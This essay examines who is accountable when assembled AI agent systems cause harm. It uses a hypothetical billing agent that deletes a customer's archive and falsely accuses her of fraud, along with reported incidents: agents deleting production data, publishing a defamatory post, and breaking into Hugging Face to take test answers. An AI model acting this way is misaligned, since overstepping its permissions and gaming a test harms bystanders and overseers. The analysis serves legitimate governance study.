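# Accountability when connected AI tools pursue goals that nobody designed them to pursue

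## How connected tools come to act like an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal over many steps with limited human supervision, although legal definitions differ. Companies build agents on purpose and advertise them as agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) dates OpenAI's first agent to January 2025. It was called Operator, and it ordered groceries and booked flights by clicking through a web browser. Similar behavior can also emerge from an assembled system, which consists of models, programs, services and data from several suppliers, connected by a person or a piece of software, even if none of the suppliers built an agent. If the system then harms someone while pursuing a goal that nobody chose, every supplier can point to a part that worked as advertised, and it is unclear who should answer for the harm.

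In a hypothetical case, a photo-printing shop stores its customers' picture archives online and has trouble with late payers. The owner pays a freelancer to automate the chasing of overdue payments. The freelancer rents access to a language model from the company that trained it, downloads an open-source control program maintained by volunteers, adds ready-made connectors to the shop's storage and email services, and creates an empty notes file. Every night the system starts up with a single instruction, to "keep unpaid balances and storage costs down". The freelancer and the shop both call it a billing automation.

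### The parts

The language model is the part that takes in a block of text, the prompt, and returns a text reply. It keeps nothing between calls, which is why *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a model in its basic form as "stateless".

The scaffold around the model is an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and sends back the results of using them. A tool is any outside service or function that the model can call, such as email, storage or payments. The model can call a tool only by returning text that names the tool and its inputs, and the scaffold then runs the tool.

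Memory here means text that the scaffold saves outside the model and puts into later prompts. The photo shop's notes file is the simplest kind. The last part is a scheduled trigger, a timer that starts the scaffold without a person present. Timers, mailboxes and text files are all old technology, and a nightly backup uses something close to three of the five parts.

### How a string of single replies becomes a lasting aim

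OpenAI has published a detailed description of the loop in one of its own products, the coding program Codex. As Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lays it out, a run goes like this:

1. The scaffold puts together a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool.
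3. If the reply requests a tool, the scaffold runs that tool and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a reply comes that requests no tool.

One run can contain hundreds of tool calls. Codex keeps every request to the model stateless, so the scaffold resends the whole history each time, and only this growing prompt connects one request to the next. When the history gets too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and the run continues from that.

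Each call to the model takes in text and returns text, just as when a person types into a chat window. The difference is who acts on the reply. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026), a paper on liability for harm by agents, compares two requests. A user who asks a model to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. A user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may not hear back until the agent has paid the airline. In the second case, the scaffold acts on the model's text without waiting for a person to review it.

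Without saved notes, the aim lasts only as long as the run. When the photo shop's scaffold shuts down for the night, the prompt disappears, and the next run, in Anthropic's words as quoted by VentureBeat, "begins with no memory of what came before". Notes files carry information from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a folder of files that the model can read and rewrite through the scaffold. Switching the feature on adds a standing instruction to check the folder before doing anything else and to record progress there, because the context might be lost at any moment. Anthropic trains the model and supplies this instruction, but the integrator stores the files on its own systems and controls them.

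A timer lets connected tools keep acting without a person prompting them. OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold for personal assistants, and its guided setup creates a "proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. Each scheduled job can have a private note that goes into the prompt at every run, and the agent can rewrite the note during a run. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in another scaffold, which inserts a stored instruction into the conversation at set intervals as an ordinary user message. The model then receives what looks like a request from a person, even if nobody has typed anything for weeks.

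On a Tuesday, the model in the photo shop's system outputs a request to write in the notes file that a certain customer has ignored two reminders and has the largest archive of any unpaid account. The scaffold writes the line and shuts down. On Wednesday it starts again from nothing, reads the file and puts the line into the prompt next to the instruction about balances and storage costs. Given the debt, the ignored reminders and the expensive archive, the model is likely to reply with a firmer measure. The scaffold carries it out and records the outcome in the file for Thursday. Each reply responds only to the text in its prompt, but the aim persists because the instruction, the file and the timer do. If the freelancer swapped in a competitor's model on Wednesday afternoon, the new model would most likely carry on from the same line.

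*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an early example of this design, the simulated town of Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program behind each character added the day's events to a running file in plain language and fed the important ones to a language model, which wrote the plan for the next day. The character's plans and observations went into the same file. Neither that file nor the photo shop's notes separate recorded facts from intentions, so a remark about a customer can work as a policy toward her the next night.

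Mistakes also persist through an agent's memory. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that deleting a faulty rule from memory may not get rid of it, because the records of what the agent did under the rule remain. A later summary of those records can produce the rule again without any change to the model. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that small errors compound when each update rewrites the last.

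### What the photo shop's system did

For the first weeks the system sends polite reminders, and some customers pay. The owner reads the notes file a few times and then stops. The storage connector came with permission to delete files as well as list them, and the freelancer did not change that setting.

In the sixth week the notes contain two lines that no person wrote. One records that customers who ignore three reminders do not answer at their private addresses. The other records that removing large archives is the quickest way to lower the storage bill. That night the system deletes the private archive of a customer who is behind with a payment. Restoring it will cost her $20,000. The system also finds her work address in an old order and sends her employer a false warning that she is involved in payment fraud. The employer suspends her while it investigates, and she loses $40,000 in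 pay.

Her losses come to $60,000. Neither the shop nor the freelancer asked for a deletion or an accusation. But both acts serve the instruction if one reads it without considering what a decent business wouldn't do.

### Runaway interactions and goal-directed behavior

Automated systems produced strange results together long before language models, and some of those results look at first like the photo shop's. In the best-known example, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon in 2011 for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices over the following days and reported what he found in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database has preserved.

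Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684,$$

a rise of nearly 27%. After $n$ rounds a starting price $p_0$ becomes $p_0 \times 1.2684^n$. Early in Eisen's watch bordeebook asked $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds multiply that by about 6.70, which gives the peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. Somebody then noticed. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is again 1.27059 times as much. Had both rules stayed in force, the price would have needed about 51 rounds, or some seven weeks, to climb from there back to its peak.

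Eisen inferred both rules from posted prices without seeing the programs, and Fortune (2020) writes only that both sellers were "apparently" using automated pricing. But the prices fit the rules to several decimal places over a week, which makes another explanation unlikely. Each rule also makes some commercial sense alone. A seller who has the book wants to be slightly cheaper than everyone else, while one who doesn't, which is Eisen's guess about bordeebook, needs a margin to buy a copy elsewhere if an order comes in. The price spiraled because of how the two rules combined. With a markup of 1.001 instead of 1.270589, the product of the two multipliers would have been about 0.9993, and the same programs would have slowly lowered the price.

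Neither program had a goal of reaching $23 million, as the end of the episode shows. When profnath's price dropped, bordeebook's price followed it down, just as it had followed it up. If Amazon had refused any price above $1,000, the spiral would have stopped there, because nothing in the rules that Eisen reconstructed would have searched for a way around the limit. This is a runaway interaction, in which fixed reactions feed one another until something outside them stops them.

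Goal-directed behavior keeps moving toward an outcome and changes course when something blocks the way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a chess program, which heads for checkmate whatever the opponent plays. An observer can see this without deciding whether the program wants to win. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes a similar distinction: a thermostat reacts and a script executes, while agency starts when a system selects and revises its behavior in relation to an aim. Formal tests of this property exist, but here it is enough to block the system's path and see what it does.

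The photo shop's system passes the rough test. When its reminders went unanswered, it took steps of a different kind toward the same end, through a different tool and to a different address. Foster attributes such flexibility to the way a system built around a language model generates its course of action at run time from the goal, the tools and whatever is in memory. An automated trading system, by contrast, carries out a policy that analysts wrote in advance. Foster describes this as the difference between an agent pursuing a goal and a process executing a program. The two booksellers' programs also carried out policies written in advance.

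The difference affects who could have prevented the harm. Anyone who saw both booksellers' rules together could have found the fault by multiplying two numbers, and either seller alone could have stopped it with a price ceiling. Reading the photo shop's scaffold line by line would have revealed nothing about fraud warnings, because that step did not exist until the night the model produced it. Someone could still have foreseen the danger in general terms, because the instruction was vague, the storage connector could delete files, and the email connector could write to anyone. The competing views disagree partly about whether foreseeing a danger in general terms is enough to make a person answerable.

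### Three meanings of "nobody designed it"

People say that nobody designed such a system to do what it did. That statement can describe three different situations, and it is a stronger excuse in some than in others.

In one situation, nobody meant to build an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for programmers, distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. The guide also notes that agents are "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", and that they are often straightforward to implement. A freelancer who starts with a fixed sequence (list the debts, draft a reminder, send it) can turn it into an agent with a small code change that lets the model choose which tool to call next. The photo shop's freelancer did this without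 ever using the word "agent". That is some evidence of what the freelancer intended, but the freelancer still chose the loop, the tools and the timer deliberately.

In other cases, somebody knowingly builds an agent, but nobody chooses the goal it comes to pursue. Yao retells a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had chosen the agent's original aim, but not the intermediate goal of buying a sponsorship. In the photo shop's case, pressuring a customer through her employer was also an intermediate goal that nobody chose, so that case involves both an unintended agent and an unchosen goal.

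In the remaining situation, no person chose the combination. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, points to shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which links models to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which links agents to one another. These standards let systems from different companies work together "where no single actor has full visibility". The set of parts can also change during a run. Bolin mentions that a server offering tools under the Model Context Protocol can change its list of tools mid-conversation. He also notes that Codex confines its own command-line tool to a restricted area of the machine, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes software whose parts have several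 owners, "none of whom determine their behaviour directly", and whose effective design keeps changing as the parts recombine.

The photo shop does not fit this last description, because the freelancer picked every connector by hand and so decided that a system able to delete archives should also be able to write emails. It would fit if the scaffold had found the email service in an online directory and connected to it unasked. The freelancer would then be harder to hold responsible.

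### The parties and the legal terms

Burgess treats the scaffold, the model and the tools as independent parts, each with its own author. The people involved are these authors and the people who connect and run the parts.

| Party | In the photo-shop case | What that party controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The company that trained the rented model | The model's training and the terms of access |
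| Scaffold maintainers | Volunteers, who charge nothing | The code of the loop and its default settings |
| Tool suppliers | The storage and email companies | What their connectors permit, including deletion |
| Integrator | The freelancer | The choice of parts, their permissions and the nightly schedule |
| Operator | The shop | The instruction, and whether anyone checked the results |
| Injured person | The customer | Nothing in the system |

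The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the operator the deployer. One person can fill several roles. A shop owner who had connected the parts without help would be both integrator and operator.

Accountability means having to explain what happened, correct it and bear the consequences. Legal liability, usually a duty to pay compensation, is one form of it. Volunteers who publish an honest explanation of a failure and change a dangerous default setting have accounted for their part, even if no court could make them pay.

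Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The customer might argue that a careful freelancer would have switched off deletion, or that a careful owner would have kept reading the notes. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, so she would need to show only that the harm came from something the defendant is legally responsible for. Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product. Legal systems differ on whether a rented model or a free scaffold counts as a product.

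Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the full sum from any one of several liable parties, who can then usually seek a contribution from the rest. If a court found the shop, the freelancer and the model maker jointly and severally liable, the customer could collect all $60,000 from the model maker. The freelancer has no money, so the model maker would bear the risk of not recovering that share. Without the rule, the customer would have to pursue each of them for a share and bear the loss of any share she couldn't collect.

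## Recorded incidents and who was blamed

The photo shop is fictional, but real systems have done most of what its system did. In the five incidents below, software caused harm that nobody admits asking for. The people who made, connected or ran the parts then gave very different answers about who was at fault.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of the share prices of large American companies, fell almost 1,000 points in minutes. It soon recovered and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), studied the trading records for almost five months before publishing a joint report.

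They traced the crash to one investor, who owned shares and wanted protection against a fall in their price. The investor sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* puts the sale at about $4.1 billion and notes that prices were already falling that day and buyers were scarce. A person could have managed the sale or passed it to a broker. Instead the investor used a program with a simple instruction, which WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarizes as selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time". If all traders together exchanged $V_{t-1}$ contracts in one minute, then in the next minute the program sold

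$$S_t = 0.09 \times V_{t-1}.$$

It sold the 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, or 3,750 a minute, which implies an average volume of roughly 42,000 a minute.

The rule makes sense if heavy volume means plenty of willing buyers, which it didn't that afternoon. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within fractions of a second. According to the joint report, these programs began to pass the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. All of those trades counted as volume, so at the rule's rate of 9%, they alone required the sale of about 2,400 more contracts. The contract's price stopped falling only after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in it for five seconds.

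This was a runaway interaction like that of the two booksellers, but with many more participants. The investor had decided to sell and each trading firm had set its own rules, but nobody had planned the combination. Nobody could have foreseen it either, because the firms were rivals and kept their programs secret.

The regulators did not name the investor, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm replied that it had been one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010). Both statements may well be true, and almost any supplier of one part of an assembled system could say the same. The regulators' 2010 joint report made no specific policy recommendations, which surprised some on Wall Street. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the report had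 not mentioned, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them.

### A deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software for running car rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it stored its data with the hosting company Railway. The model, the scaffold and the hosting therefore came from three suppliers, and PocketOS was both integrator and operator.

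An AI agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system that programmers use for testing. It instead deleted the live production database that car rental businesses depended on, using a single command that took nine seconds. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to April 24. Railway, the hosting provider, stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so the command erased those too.

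Nobody had deliberately given the agent the power to do this. According to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to send the command. PocketOS had created the token, which works like a password for programs, for routine work on internet domains. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post preserved by Readwise that the company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could also delete production data.

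Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", Cursor and Railway, in a passage reproduced in FreeBSD Forums' *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company that had trained the model was not one of his main targets. He also faulted the industry for connecting agents to live systems before making the connections safe, and he hired lawyers, according to Global Community Weekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an AI agent access to the production environment. That is a little unfair to Crane if his account of the token is right, but he had still let an agent run on a machine that held a working credential.

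People at Railway disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong there. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", as gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes him. But the command had worked as documented. In a Railway support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help after losing a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. An employee answered that the command deleted volumes immediately and permanently, that this was documented, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the website's dashboard. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had honored an authenticated request just as it would have if a person had typed it.

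Even so, Railway changed the command to delay every deletion by 48 hours, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reads Railway's blog post as an apparent admission of some culpability. Railway thus took responsibility for its part, whether or not it legally owed PocketOS anything.

The agent also produced what Crane called a written confession, a list of the safety rules it had violated. This is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model asked to explain a disaster will return a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what produced the command. The list does suggest that the rules were in the text the model had received. If so, written rules failed to prevent a deletion that a 48-hour delay would have made harmless.

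PocketOS knew it was running an agent, but nobody chose the intermediate goal of deleting a volume. Nor was the coding agent deliberately given the ability to erase production data; it gained that ability during the run, when it found the token. The photo shop's freelancer, by contrast, had installed the storage connector on purpose.

In July 2025, nine months earlier, a similar loss had led to a much simpler dispute. A user named Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent on the company's development platform. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Replit supplied both products, so Lemkin had one company to complain to, and its chief executive apologized. Crane had to divide his complaint between suppliers, and each could say the failure happened in the other's product.

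### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free software library that scientists and programmers use to draw charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it. Willison (2026) describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account, which appeared to belong to an OpenClaw agent, replied with a link to a blog post it had written. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and contained invented facts. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

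The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days later. Shambaugh published the operator's account, with his own analysis, in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had wanted to see whether an agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, could contribute to scientific software by finding and fixing bugs and submitting the fixes. The agent used OpenClaw as its scaffold, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

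The arrangement was much like the photo shop's. The operator told the agent to create timed reminders for almost everything and to manage them itself. The agent had a blog, which the operator could read instead of getting messages. The operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words, and when the agent reported a comment on its work, usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional" and did nothing else. The agent ran for another six days.

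At the start of each session, the scaffold gives the model a settings file called SOUL.md. The file described the model as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right, to push back when necessary, and to champion free speech. It prohibited the model from being offensive or leaking private information, and everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

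Who wrote the file is less certain than it seems. OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to edit it, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Some of the lines contain human spelling mistakes, while others read like a model's prose. Shambaugh considered several explanations and put odds on them:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
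| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval | 75% |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it and approved it | 20% |
| A human wrote it, or prompted it by hand, while posing as an agent | 5% |

The 75% covers a range of cases. At one end, the operator wrote a combative settings file, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. At the other, the agent gradually made the file combative through its own edits, and no person chose that character for it. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between. His evidence that the agent acted alone includes a continuous 59-hour run of activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous, the settings file may be invented, and the only activity logs are on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

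The Decoder reports that the operator apologized and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. Shambaugh called the apology half-hearted. Because the operator stayed anonymous, Shambaugh had nobody to sue and no employer or insurer to approach. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive.

If the operator's account is honest, they built the agent deliberately but did not choose its goal of shaming a maintainer. This excuses the operator less than it seems to, because they had repeatedly told the agent to handle disputes by itself. OpenClaw's maintainers also bear a small part of the responsibility, because they invited the agent, in their default file, to rewrite its own character.

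### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and it did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it during an internal test of their ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. The models had taken test answers from Hugging Face's production database. The incident is useful mainly as a contrast, because one company had trained the models, run the scaffold, written the test and switched off some of the usual safeguards for it.

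OpenAI owned all the models involved, so nobody could argue about which supplier had caused the harm. It contacted Hugging Face to take responsibility, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Instead of suing, he asked OpenAI for a public record of everything the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power that developers could use to build defenses, The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports.

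The argument moved to what OpenAI had known and intended. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that two OpenAI staff members described the incident at a security conference in August and stressed that the models had acted in ways the company "did not intend". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company's technical report later that month described a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers want) as much as of security.

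Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to that vocabulary. They think that words like "rogue" direct attention to the model's behavior and away from decisions by managers. Using OpenAI's own disclosures, they set out a sequence in which people repeatedly had the chance to stop:

- On May 26 an internal team noticed agents getting internet access that the rules forbade, and did not shut them down.
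- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test could go on.
- On July 5 another alert revealed a serious compromise inside OpenAI's own research systems. The company applied partial fixes and resumed the work on July 7.
- From July 10 to 13 about 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face.
- On July 23 OpenAI shut down the research models, and on July 29 it found one last copy still running.

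This is strong evidence for their view of the case. Lack of intent is a much better excuse for a first surprise than for conduct that staff had already seen and allowed to continue. Their argument is harder to extend to PocketOS, where the warning signs, such as the token's excessive power and the missing delay, were spread across different companies, and no single manager received seven weeks of alerts.

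In September a nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group alleges that employees or officers caused the intrusion into Hugging Face with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It seeks a court order against further intrusions, not damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI has publicly accepted that its models carried out the intrusion, but it called the suit "completely without merit". Federal and state authorities have opened inquiries, and members of Congress have proposed new legislation.

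As in the other cases with language models, the agents were created deliberately. OpenAI chose the goal of passing the test but says it did not choose the intermediate goal of breaking into another company to get the answers.

### Limits of the incident record

Harm becomes public when somebody with an audience publicizes it. Crane and Lemkin wrote on social media, and Shambaugh had a blog that programmers read. The Railway customer who lost a volume to the same command on April 13 posted in a support forum, and the loss attracted little notice. It is unclear whether an AI agent sent the command in that case.

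Companies also choose what to disclose and when. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reports that OpenAI waited weeks to disclose an earlier incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki forum. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since said that more incidents will come out, none as severe as those already public. Anthropic found three cases of its own only when it searched for them after the Hugging Face intrusion. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behavior by agents. With so many possible cases, the few well-known ones cannot show how often such harm happens or which kind is most common.

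Investigating an incident is also expensive. Forlini reports that OpenAI searched more than 7 billion logs and used 3 million hours of processor time, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. A freelancer or a photo shop could not afford that, and reconstructing events is difficult even for those who can afford it.

The evidence for most of these incidents comes from people with something at stake. Accounts conflict on whether PocketOS lost its data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" in a summary labeled "AI generated". Crane also spoke of serious gaps at first, but Railway later announced a full recovery. A count of harms based on such databases would probably overstate this one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly all public knowledge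 of the Hugging Face intrusion comes from a few documents, most of them by the two companies. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The Flash Crash is the only one of these incidents in which investigators with legal powers examined every participant's trades, and even they left out a man whom prosecutors later charged.

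Also, none of the five incidents fully matches the photo shop's case. In the four that involve language models, somebody had knowingly started a product or test that its makers called an agent. The Flash Crash had no intended agent, but it was only a runaway interaction. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents adopt intermediate goals nobody chose, but much weaker evidence about agents that nobody meant to build.

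Such cases may be more common than the records suggest. Reporters and database editors search for words like "agent" and for the names of well-known products. A shop that thinks of its system as billing automation would probably call the deleted archive a billing error, if it told anyone about it. The customer whose employer received an email in the shop's name might never learn that a language model wrote it.

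## The view that nobody can fairly be blamed

Everyone connected with the photo shop has an excuse that is at least partly true. The owner asked only for lower balances and storage costs. The freelancer connected ordinary services to a rented model, and the company that trained the model had never heard of the shop. Philosophers call a harm a responsibility gap when nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. If the customer's $60,000 loss is such a gap, all these excuses hold, and it would be unjust to blame anyone for it.

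### Knowledge and control

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) introduced that term for machines that learn. He starts from the familiar idea that a person is responsible for an act only if she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who had that kind of control. Someone who uses a candle as intended and burns down his house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't have to expect candles to explode.

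Machines that learn upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings while in use. Nobody in the building had ordered it either. As a general argument, this becomes:

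1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she could have known about it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A machine that keeps adapting to its surroundings does things that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
3. Nobody else is in a better position to predict or control them.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone for those things.

Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

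The second premise only partly fits the photo shop, because its model learned nothing in six weeks. Only the notes file changed, and anyone could open it. Matthias distinguishes programs that store knowledge as readable symbols, which people can inspect and correct at any time, from neural networks, which they can only test from outside. The photo shop's system combines the two. Nobody could have predicted from the model's internals what it would return on the night of the deletion, but the line recommending the removal of large archives was in plain English. The shop's owner had less control than the owner of a candle but much more than the executive on the 34th floor.

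In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) restate the problem for current AI. They argue that the law works as long as either the user controls what the system does or the maker can foresee it. Someone who drafts a contract with a chatbot has control, and the maker of a narrow diagnostic tool can foresee its uses. A system that chooses its own steps is harder for the user to control and harder for the maker to predict.

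They also describe how a legal system that still insists on finding a culprit may blame the nearest human, however little that person could have done to prevent the harm. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". Their example is a driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash in a Tesla running on Autopilot. In the photo shop's case, the nearest human is a freelancer with no money and no lawyer. Protecting such people from undeserved blame is the best moral reason to take the responsibility gap seriously.

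### Many hands

Matthias's elevator has a single manufacturer, but a different difficulty arises when many people each contribute a little. Nissenbaum discussed this as the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) defines the problem as the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility for outcomes that several people caused. Each contribution may be too small or too innocent to deserve blame, even though together they cause a disaster.

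Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers that erode accountability, and she looked for ways to reverse the trend rather than concluding that nobody is to blame. Another barrier was the habit of blaming the computer. Eight years later Matthias wrote that the errors of adaptive machines "must be attributed to the machine itself", which is close to what she had warned against.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have used small voting tables to show that a group can reach a conclusion its members reject. Suppose the freelancer had tried to be careful and set up the scaffold to ask three models from different companies the same three questions before deleting an archive. The scaffold takes the majority answer to each question and may delete the archive only if all three majority answers are yes.

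| | Is the debt genuine? | Has she had fair warning? | Does she have copies of her pictures? | Should the archive go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scaffold deletes the archive, even though each model's answers, taken alone, would have saved it. Each of the three companies can produce an accurate log showing that its model's answers supported keeping the archive.

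The table is a better defence for the three companies than for the freelancer, who chose the counting rule that led to the deletion. If the scaffold had put only the final question to a vote, the models would have voted three to nil to keep the archive. A short program could also have revealed the danger before the system went live. Three yes-or-no answers from each of three models can form $2^9 = 512$ patterns, and the program would have listed the exactly six in which every model votes against deletion but the archive is deleted anyway. The excuse of many hands is stronger when no person chose the rule for combining the parts.

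### What experiments showed, and when

Courts have their own tests of foreseeability, but what people could have known at a given date is a question of fact, and published experiments provide part of the answer.

Pan and colleagues reported in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (early 2024) that feedback loops led models to optimize a stated goal with harmful side effects. One system in the study repeatedly rewrote Twitter posts to attract more engagement. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, which nobody had requested. The photo shop's system has the same structure, with unpaid balances in place of engagement.

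Later that year, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested two models working on one task. They took 100 programming problems, each with three possible security flaws, and looked for code that worked but contained the intended flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the more capable model, nearly always refused and never succeeded. Llama 2 70B was willing, but it succeeded in only 2% of cases in a single step, and in 3.3% when it first wrote clean code and then added the flaw. When Opus wrote the clean code and Llama added the flaw, the rate rose to 42.7%. The gain was smaller with other partners, such as Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24.3% of cases alone and 49.7% with Opus. GPT-4 graded the results, which the researchers list as a limitation.

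Nugteren cites the result as a failure that "emerged solely from interaction". This description leaves out the person who planned the attack, divided up the work and asked Llama for the flaw. The study shows that combining models has a large effect, but it cannot show that harm arises without anyone intending it. From June 2024, it gave model makers evidence that testing a model alone does not reveal what harm it can contribute to.

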